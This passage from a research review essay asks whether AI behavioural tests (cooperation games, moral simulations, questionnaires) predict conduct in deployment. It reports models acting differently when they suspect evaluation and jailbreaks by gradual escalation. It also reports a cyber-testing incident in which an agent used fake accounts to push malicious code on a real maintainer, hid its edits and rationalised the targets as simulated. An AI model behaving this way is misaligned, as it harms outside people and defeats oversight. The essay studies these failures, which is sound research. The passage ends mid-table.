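Models can still differ consistently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because Opus played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, while Nano also played against other models. But Opus cooperated in 93% of the rounds that followed cooperation by its opponent, and Nano in only 2%, so the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap. All four of Anthropic's larger models had rates between 69% and 71.5%, which suggests that a company's training methods have a lasting effect on how much its models cooperate.

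Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining games, so cooperation in one game doesn't imply every kind of generosity. A model's tendency to cooperate may not carry over to newer versions either. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its model should therefore treat the old game results as out of date.

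Two models with similar average cooperation rates can also behave very differently once retaliation is impossible. Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and in the tenth a player can betray the other without risking retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. If a model behaves well only while someone can punish it later, a test without a final round will overstate how well it behaves when nobody can punish it.

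Training models to reason may make them less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with each copy receiving 20 tokens per round. In every round, each copy could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The researchers counted a copy as a free rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

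| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |

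People in the experiment that inspired this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but the reasoning models all came from one company and differed from the others in more than their reasoning. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself causes selfishness. Affonso later found high rates of cooperation in Gemini 3 Pro, which also shows that a strong reasoning model need not be a free rider.

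### The same dilemmas in business settings

Games with neutral wording leave out most of what makes a decision moral. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Piedrahita et al., 2025) introduces MoralSim, a testbed that puts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game into business settings. In one, partners in a joint venture have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, two companies choose between a cheap but polluting cleaning product and a safe one.

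In the third setting, the model runs an AI company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose 100 new users are choosing between this company and its only rival. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 and each gets 30. Whatever the rival does, a company gets more users by violating privacy than by respecting it, yet both would do better if neither violated it. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting also harms the users, who aren't players in the game.

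Backmann and colleagues compared these settings with neutral versions of the same games. A model's score is the share of rounds in which it cooperated or the share of its money it contributed.

| Model | Neutral game | Moral setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
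| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

The moral settings raised every model's score, and the average rose from 17% to 41%. Scores in the neutral game were therefore far too low as estimates of scores in the moral settings, but they predicted the models' ranking well. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.89. This is some of the best evidence that models differ in a lasting way, although both versions had the same payoffs and opponents, which probably raised the correlation.

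The scores also depended on the situation. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when a bad month could put them out of business. Most behaved best when a contract with a partner was at stake and worst when users' privacy was at stake, even though violating privacy hurts people who have no part in the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat partners better than competitors.

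Rewording mattered much less here than in the abstract games. Three paraphrases of the prompt changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 percentage points. A detailed setting may leave less room for different interpretations, but the check covered only two models and two versions of the test.

MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early testbed by Alexander Pan and colleagues, tests models in choose-your-own-adventure text games. It scores the harmful choices a model makes while pursuing rewards, so researchers can measure the trade-off between behaving ethically and doing well in the game.

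### Paying to spare animals

A model in a business simulation can often tell from the story which choice is ethical. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid a harm that isn't part of their task. A model controls two tractors that bring in corn before a shift ends. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, which uses no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually uses two units out of about 200. Driving over a rock uses ten units and damages the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and how much fuel each choice would use.

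Each model played 30 shifts with each of two system prompts. One stated that the team would be scored on its harvest, its teamwork and its morality, without defining morality or mentioning animals. The other left morality out. With the first prompt, models drove over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). With the second, every model drove over at least 84% of the animals. For five of the six reasoning models, removing the mention of morality raised the rate from under 6% to above 84%.

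GPT-5.6 Terra therefore spared animals in the first version mostly because of the prompt. A developer who used only that version would conclude that the model almost never kills an animal to save fuel, while one who used only the second would conclude that it nearly always does. Few companies tell a model that they are scoring its morality, so the second prompt is probably closer to ordinary use. But a model might kill freely because it recognizes that it is in a game and the animals aren't real. If so, the second version would overstate how callous it would be with a real tractor.

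The moral instruction was also easy to weaken. When Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about how the tractor works, the rate rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Filler text of the same length had no effect, so prompt length wasn't the cause. Real system prompts often contain pages of operating instructions, so tests with short prompts may overstate how well a moral instruction works in deployment.

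HarvestBench also allows a rare comparison between two tests of the same value, because four of its models had already taken a test of compassion for animals. In that test, the model acts as a travel agent and can steer customers away from harmful attractions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best of the four as a travel agent and worst on HarvestBench. The travel test measures whether a model notices a harm that nobody has mentioned, while HarvestBench measures whether it will give something up to avoid a harm in plain view. Four models are too few to show how rankings on the two tests relate in general, but the result is what we would expect under the matching view.

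### Steering a model toward generosity

Researchers can also look inside a model for a common cause of its choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They looked for a pattern of activity linked to generosity in the dictator game, then tested whether strengthening it changed the model's choices in other games.

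A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. Zhang and colleagues gave the model two prompts for the dictator game that differed in a single word, which made the player either generous or selfish. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (5, 2) for the generous prompt and (1, 4) for the selfish one. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (4, −2), the direction from selfish to generous.

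To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers a neutral prompt. If the activations are normally (3, 3), adding the direction once makes them (7, 1), and subtracting it once makes them (−1, 5). The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. In the actual study, the direction combined 655 features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program had extracted from the activations.

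Steering worked in the dictator game, and the same steering direction also changed the model's choices in the ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As a sender in the trust game, the model normally passed on 16% of its money, but it passed on 43% when steered toward generosity and 3% when steered toward selfishness. The direction had almost no effect on its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model choose larger numbers. This is good evidence that one internal factor can influence several kinds of sharing.

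Even if steering along one shared direction changes a model's behavior in several games, its ordinary behavior in one game may not predict its behavior in another, because prompts and game rules can still determine most of what it does. Without steering, the same model gave away 46% of its money in the dictator game but passed on only 16% in the trust game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, the model's cooperation rate fell by 40 percentage points.

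The steering study doesn't show whether its results transfer to work, because in all its games the model chooses a number that divides money between itself and someone else. A coding agent that could fake a test result has nothing to divide, and it may take hundreds of steps before it gets the chance. The steering direction might represent fairness in general, in which case steering could also make the agent more honest, or it might represent only how a generous person splits money. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by steering the model during a simulated job and counting how often it cheats.

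*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models' behavior in games predicts how well teams of them do scientific work, and notes that earlier studies had not tested whether such behavior predicts performance in realistic joint tasks. But good performance doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a team of models could cooperate smoothly while fabricating data.

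### Games the models have read about

A model may also split evenly because it memorized that answer in training. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that well-known games and their solutions appear thousands of times in training text, so a model might behave differently in a situation that no textbook describes.

Bin Tareaf tested twelve models on an ultimatum game with changed payoffs. A responder who refused an offer got 40 points instead of nothing, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one model consistently refused these offers, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another accepted offers of 10 points every time. A third refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning a few points less each time than if it had refused. Its threshold was close to the one people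 usually have in the ordinary game.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen models of six sizes playing the public goods game. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, which is the textbook result. But they didn't contribute less when told in the prompt that it was the last round. Teo concludes that the models recognize a type of game and retrieve a standard way to play it, without working out what to do in the current round.

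One reply is that a choice made from recall still counts as real behavior. People also play by analogy, as the Orma did when they treated the public goods game as a village collection. If a model makes a real purchasing decision by recalling what it has read about honest purchasing, it will buy honestly, at least where that reading applies. Recall becomes a problem for forecasting when the model is more familiar with the test than with the job. Researchers can reduce this problem by inventing new games or changing the payoffs, so that a model repeating the textbook answer would choose differently from one responding to the situation.

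The objection also weakens as models get better at responding to the payoffs they are given. Affonso found that newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, do change their behavior in the last round. However, last-round betrayal is a textbook result, so the models may be recalling it.

### Nothing to gain or lose

A deeper objection is that models have no stake in the outcome. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that cooperation is a problem only for someone who could do better by acting against the group. A language model learned to predict text about people in that position but is never in it, so it may describe or imitate cooperation very well without facing a conflict between its own interest and the group's.

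A pilot study used 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. Groups of four withdrew supplies from a shared store over eight periods. For some agents, the payoffs were only words in the prompt. Others had a reserve that started at 50 units, grew with each withdrawal and shrank by 20 every period, and they were out of the game if it reached zero. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to withdraw an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units per period.

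Afterwards, the agents stated how much they would withdraw for each amount the others might take. When the others took little, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take about 12 units less than those without one, and Nova agents about 9 less. In both cases, this brought their plans closer to the amount they needed to survive. The Claude agents' plans hardly differed with or without a reserve. None of the 540 agents planned to free-ride, whereas about 30% of people do in a similar task. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, depending on the model, because they withdrew too little.

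The absence of free riders is weak evidence for the argument, because the simulation gave agents nobody to exploit. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the program granted every request in full and that one agent's withdrawals never affected another's reserve. The bankruptcies are more interesting, because those agents held back as if the store were scarce and so failed to meet the one requirement that had consequences for them. This fits the idea that they were following a familiar story about sharing, but some may have miscalculated.

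The argument undermines the usual interpretation of a gift as altruism, but even if it is right, a test can still predict what a model will do. A model that fabricates supplier bids harms the supplier whether or not it cares about profit. A better test makes the ethical choice work against the model's assigned goal. HarvestBench does this with detours that use up fuel, although the setback was small enough that the model that spared the most animals also brought in the best harvest.

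Models also respond to hypothetical payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that all the models tested contributed more to a public fund when the prompt said it would grow by a larger factor. Downes and colleagues expect better reasoning to strengthen this tendency, so that reasoning models cheat or cooperate more depending on which the stated incentives reward. Existing results mostly fit this prediction. Several reasoning models free-rode in a public goods game that rewarded it, but in HarvestBench, where the prompt listed morality among the goals, models ran over far more animals when Brazilek and colleagues turned their reasoning off. If this pattern holds, a test is more likely to predict how a reasoning model behaves in a job when the test's prompt rewards the same things as the job.

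## Do a model's moral answers predict its actions?

Games and simulated jobs at least make a model choose what to do, whereas many tests only describe a situation and ask the model what it values or what somebody should do. A researcher can put thousands of these questions to a model and grade the answers automatically. But such tests help predict behavior in deployment only if models that give better answers also act better.

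### What people say and what they do

Psychologists have compared answers with actions in people. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave participants ten variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. Later, in a laboratory, the participants faced one cage holding five mice and another holding a single mouse. A machine would shock the five mice after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, but participants didn't know that.

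Of about 190 people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of about 80 others who only read a description of the same choice said they would. Refusal was therefore about twice as common among those who only read the description, at 34% compared with 16%.

Answers to the ten dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button, although they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. In a group of that size, a correlation of about 0.14 would be significant, so the study is evidence against a strong relationship but could have missed a weak one. The dilemmas also didn't closely match the decision about the mice, since somebody who would never kill one person to save five might still shock one mouse to spare five. Nobody answered the question about mice and then faced the cages, so the study doesn't show how well a closely matched question predicts what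 an individual does.

In *What We Say and What We Do*, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would hurt someone else for money. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could keep up to £1, but the more they kept, the stronger the electric shock to another person. When the offer was hypothetical, 64% of people said they would never shock anyone for money, but 96% took some of the money when it and the shocks seemed real.

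People were more selfish than they predicted in this experiment, while in the mouse experiment they were more willing to harm one animal to spare five, so no single correction would fix both sets of answers. But FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's hypothetical answers moved closer to their real behavior as the description included more of the context, as the matching view predicts.

Moral expertise doesn't close the gap between what people say and what they do either. Studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and others found that professional ethicists vote and answer students' emails about as often as other professors do. People's opinions on eating meat are only weakly related to what they eat, yet students who take a class on the ethics of meat do eat less of it. So an argument can change behavior in the expected direction even where opinions are poor predictors of who behaves better than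 whom.

### The case against questionnaires

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the gap is likely to be large for AI agents too. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model information, tools and memory and turns its text into actions. A questionnaire tests the model without the scaffold. To draw conclusions about an agent, a researcher has to assume that the model's answers predict its behavior inside a scaffold, and that its behavior there in one situation predicts its behavior in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly dispute the first assumption, citing four differences between describing an act and doing it.

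The first difference is in the inputs. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. A working agent would find the news in an email, alongside unrelated text such as lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with no mention that it could copy itself. The questionnaire could therefore overstate the danger, because the agent might never think of copying itself, or understate it, because the question makes the moral issue obvious.

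They add that models often change their answers when a question is reworded, and that two contradictory answers about the same situation can't both be right. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because an agent's actions vary too. A company therefore needs to know how often an agent would take a given action, and answers to many wordings of a question could in principle provide an estimate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging the answers helps when the possible behaviors differ in kind, but that objection is weak for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether an agent copies itself.

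The second difference is in the available actions. A questionnaire often offers two or three options, while an agent with a keyboard and mouse can in principle do whatever a remote worker can. As evidence that tools change what a model does, they cite an experiment in which a model with tools answered 27.3% of questions about dates correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that tools can make a model more capable, but not that they change how ethically it behaves.

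Third, an agent acts repeatedly and responds to what happens. Mark Russinovich and colleagues got GPT-4 to break its rules in 56% of attempts by gradually escalating a conversation. Testing only the model's first answer would probably have missed this, though the result shows how it behaves under attack, not in ordinary work.

Finally, a scaffold can change how a model reasons by prompting it to plan or by storing what it did earlier. Some of the evidence for this is also about skill. For example, one planning method raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. A more relevant finding is that models act covertly less often after they are trained to recall safety rules while reasoning. However, a researcher can also let a model reason before it answers a questionnaire, which would remove part of this difference.

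The best evidence for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's conclusion comes from comparing how models behave in chats and as agents. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refuse harmful requests in a chat, but agents built on the same models often carry them out. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. A developer who used only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the agent. Still, refusing a request in a chat is itself a behavior, so neither study compares what a model says it values with what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

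### Why answers could still be informative

The best reply is that answers and actions may have a common cause. If training gives a model a lasting aversion to deceit, that aversion could shape both its answers about lying and its actions as an agent, even if the two situations look very different.

A model might also be able to predict its own behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models could then describe this tendency without being trained to. In another experiment, models predicted their own responses better than other models given the same training on those responses. But this worked only for simple features, such as the second character of an answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that predicting what an agent would do is much harder, because the model has to imagine all the details the question leaves out. The worst behavior may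 also occur only in rare cases the model wouldn't think of. Even a model that predicted its behavior correctly might not report it, since training on people's ratings can teach models to say what people like to hear.

But a questionnaire could still rank models correctly even if each one overstates its virtue. Whether it does so is a matter of measurement.

### Questionnaires compared with behavior

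Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard psychological questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then compared the scores of 16 of these models with behavior on a related task. (The other model didn't follow the instructions for the tasks well enough.)

| Trait | What the questionnaire measures | What the task measures | Relationship across models |
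|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Agreement with sexist statements | Stereotyped language in reference letters for men and women | Negative |
| Racism | Agreement with statements that blame Black people for their disadvantages | Whether white users get recommendations for better-off neighborhoods than Black users | Negative |
| Morality | Importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Whether advice on everyday dilemmas upholds each of these values | Weakly positive at best |

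Models with lower sexism scores on the questionnaire tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity. In the housing task, larger models tended to treat the two groups more unequally than smaller models from the same family, despite having lower racism scores.

Random noise in the answers can't systematically make a correlation negative. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, training models harder against offensive statements would improve their questionnaire scores without necessarily changing the letters they write.

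Agreement between questionnaires is poor evidence that any of them predicts behavior. The models' scores on different questionnaires were related to one another much as they are in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. A researcher who checked only the questionnaires might have trusted them because of this pattern.

With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate positive relationship. The morality task also compares models' statements only with their other statements, not with their actions. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that a model acts on its advice, for example that one which advises a user to report a colleague would make such a report itself.

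*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a model's answers with its actions. It contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to favor one of two values, such as loyalty or fairness, while using tools in a simulated environment. Another model grades the whole sequence of actions. For four models, the researchers also turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions, with the competing courses of action as the options. By their account, the same model showed strikingly different values in the two formats.

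Part of that difference may come from the scaffold rather than the move from words to actions, because a model's values also change from one scaffold to another. The researchers ran three models in a basic scaffold and in two or three others, and ranked five moral values by how strongly each agent favored them. Across the seven comparisons with the basic scaffold, the rank correlation ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and averages 0.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put authority last in the basic scaffold and second in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These figures are rough because there are only five values to rank. But if a model's answers and actions had an average correlation of 0.6, they would agree no less than its actions in different scaffolds do.

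Multiple-choice questions also state the conflict in their options, while the agent tasks deliberately leave it for the model to notice. A model might sincerely rank privacy above speed and still share a customer's file because nothing in the task drew attention to privacy. Similarly, the models in HarvestBench rarely spared animals when the prompt didn't mention morality.

### Unstable verdicts

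A model whose answer doesn't match its action may hold to one answer and act against it, or it may have no stable answer. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measured how stable models' actions are in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a single choice that reasonable people could make either way.

In the first scenario, a model monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for approval, but an engineer asks it to step in at once. In the second, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what data it collects. The agent can answer directly or just link to the privacy policy, which is the preferred response under its instructions. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings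 and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model.

Rewording alone changed some models' choices almost completely. At one level of seriousness, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Stability in one job also did little to predict stability in another. On an overall stability scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the privacy question.

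The overall score includes a measure called decisiveness, which is low when a model's choices are split evenly. If *p* is the share of runs in which the model takes the action, averaged over the five wordings, decisiveness at one level of seriousness is

*D* = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

A model that always or never acts has a decisiveness score (*D*) of 1, and one that acts half the time scores 0. In the privacy job, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produces opposite choices about half the time, but the measure can't establish that. Suppose a model always answers the customer under three wordings and never does under the other two. Then *p* is 0.6 and *D* is only 0.04, even though the wording perfectly predicts its choice. That model is reacting to the wording, but it could have the same score as a model that chooses at random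 under every wording.

Some models behaved consistently in particular jobs. In the privacy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the customer what data the company collects, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference in 85–90% of runs. A researcher could reasonably ask either model what it would do in this job and compare the answer with its actions. If a model's choice changes with each wording, no single answer could match all its actions.

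Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for the instability. A model may have a consistent policy that irrelevant details partly obscure, and training it on many wordings might then help. Or it may have no consistent policy and only react to particular wordings, in which case only restrictions on how companies deploy it would help.

### Telling instability from contradiction

Three hypothetical models could each fake a test result. A researcher who asks each model one question and observes one action can't tell these cases apart. The last column assumes that the researcher pairs one answer with one action at random.

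| Model | Says it would refuse | Refuses when acting | Answer and action disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Unstable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Contradictory | 95% | 5% | 90.5% |

A single mismatch could come from any of the three. The researcher needs to ask the question in many wordings, run the task in many wordings, and report both rates. If both rates are stable and far apart, the model's answers contradict its actions. If either is near 50%, she should check whether the model chooses at random or follows the wording. If it follows the wording, a company that knows which prompts it will use may be able to forecast the model's behavior.

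Even if a model reliably says one thing and does the opposite, it may not know that it is acting against its answer, because it may have missed the moral issue while working. A researcher could test this by turning the question into the task one step at a time, first placing the key fact among ordinary emails, then removing the listed options, then adding tools. If the behavior changes when the key fact becomes hard to find, the model probably didn't notice it. If the model identifies the harm during the task and goes ahead anyway, as most models did in a UK replay of a real incident, failure to notice can't explain its behavior.

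Researchers can also start with a model whose behavior they already know. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose testing assessments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. If a questionnaire can't distinguish a model that reliably fakes test results from one that doesn't, it isn't measuring that behavior, however stable the answers are. If it can, researchers can then retrain the dishonest model until its answers improve and check whether it also stops faking results.

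## Does a model act differently when it believes it is being tested?

A model that recognizes researchers are testing it (evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would in deployment, much as Levitt and List expect of people under scrutiny. But it may behave worse if it thinks the people and systems it acts on aren't real (simulation awareness), because it believes nobody can be harmed.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing, 1% when it suspects an ethics test, and 40% when it thinks everything is simulated. In deployment it rarely suspects either, so its deployment rate is about 10%. If it suspects an ethics test in 70% of test runs and nothing in the rest, the test rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, about a third of the deployment rate. If it instead thinks 70% of the test runs are simulated, the test rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, about three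 times the deployment rate. A researcher who knows only the test rate can't tell whether it is too low or too high.

### How easily models recognize tests

To measure evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labeled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabeled seemed to involve users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

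The detector's only task was to spot tests. A model working on another task may never check whether it is being tested, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it did so in tests of scheming and of cheating on tasks.

| Measure of awareness | Alignment tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy labels the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
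| The model reasons about the oversight process | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| The model says it is being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations that the researchers replayed, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

The first and last rows differ greatly. GPT-5.2 can recognize almost any of these tests when asked, but it says unprompted that it is being tested in at most about a quarter of runs. It may sometimes notice without writing that down. The middle row is harder to interpret, because a model can think about who will check its work without believing that it is in a test.

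None of these figures measures a change in behavior. Williams and colleagues had another model judge whether GPT-5.2's thoughts about being tested influenced its decisions, and it reported an influence more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But reading the reasoning afterwards can't show what GPT-5.2 would have done without those thoughts.

To find out, researchers have to change what a model believes about being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, who built the scheming tests in OpenAI's comparison, reported causal evidence of this kind in 2025. The models they tested took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Scheming tests can therefore make a model look better behaved than it is.

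### A test that reached real people

The best evidence on simulation awareness comes from tests that went wrong. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one that it ran in July 2026. AISI asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

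In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

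The 21% figure is hard to apply to other work because AISI had told the agents to attack something, though not these people, and hadn't told them to avoid deceiving anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the overstepping, which also happened in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed. AISI said at the time that it couldn't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

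### Replaying the incident with corrected notes

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, so the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, to change the information it had. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 corrections, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that they weren't authorized targets.

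Mythos 5 then continued the task for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same notes and asked it about the attack instead of letting it continue.

With about four corrections, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the rules, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 corrections, it still went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as low as about 86%. The researchers then added a section stating that the people were real and that the model must not attack them, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

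The corrections changed what Mythos 5 said about the situation, but only a direct order usually stopped the attack. The corrected notes still listed the attack's next steps, so Mythos 5 may have followed its own plan without weighing it against the corrections. That would be a serious fault in an agent that works for long periods from its own notes, but it would also make the replays better evidence about whether a model will abandon an attack than about whether it will start one.

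Mythos 5 might also have continued because it realized it was in a replay. In just 9% of runs, its reasoning included the possibility that the results of its actions were simulated, so this probably explains few of the attacks.

### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

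Of the three hypothetical models that might fake a test result, Mythos 5 is closest to the contradictory one. With all the corrections in place, its answers were consistent with each other and so were its actions, but the answers conflicted with the actions. However, it gave those answers only because someone asked. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs they may not have thought about harm, and a well-timed question might have stopped some of them.

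A question is less likely to help if the model explains the harm away. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. It also argued that a real exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise.

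Every bad argument Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they didn't have the training data to check.

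A more innocent possibility is that Mythos 5 assumes anything doubtful is simulated, whether or not that helps it, because Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments. But a fixed assumption wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these attacks. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and evidence for a link in only one.

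### A hundred simulated scenarios

The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise started with notes about failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They ran each model 200 to 500 times.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Said its tool results were fabricated |
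|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
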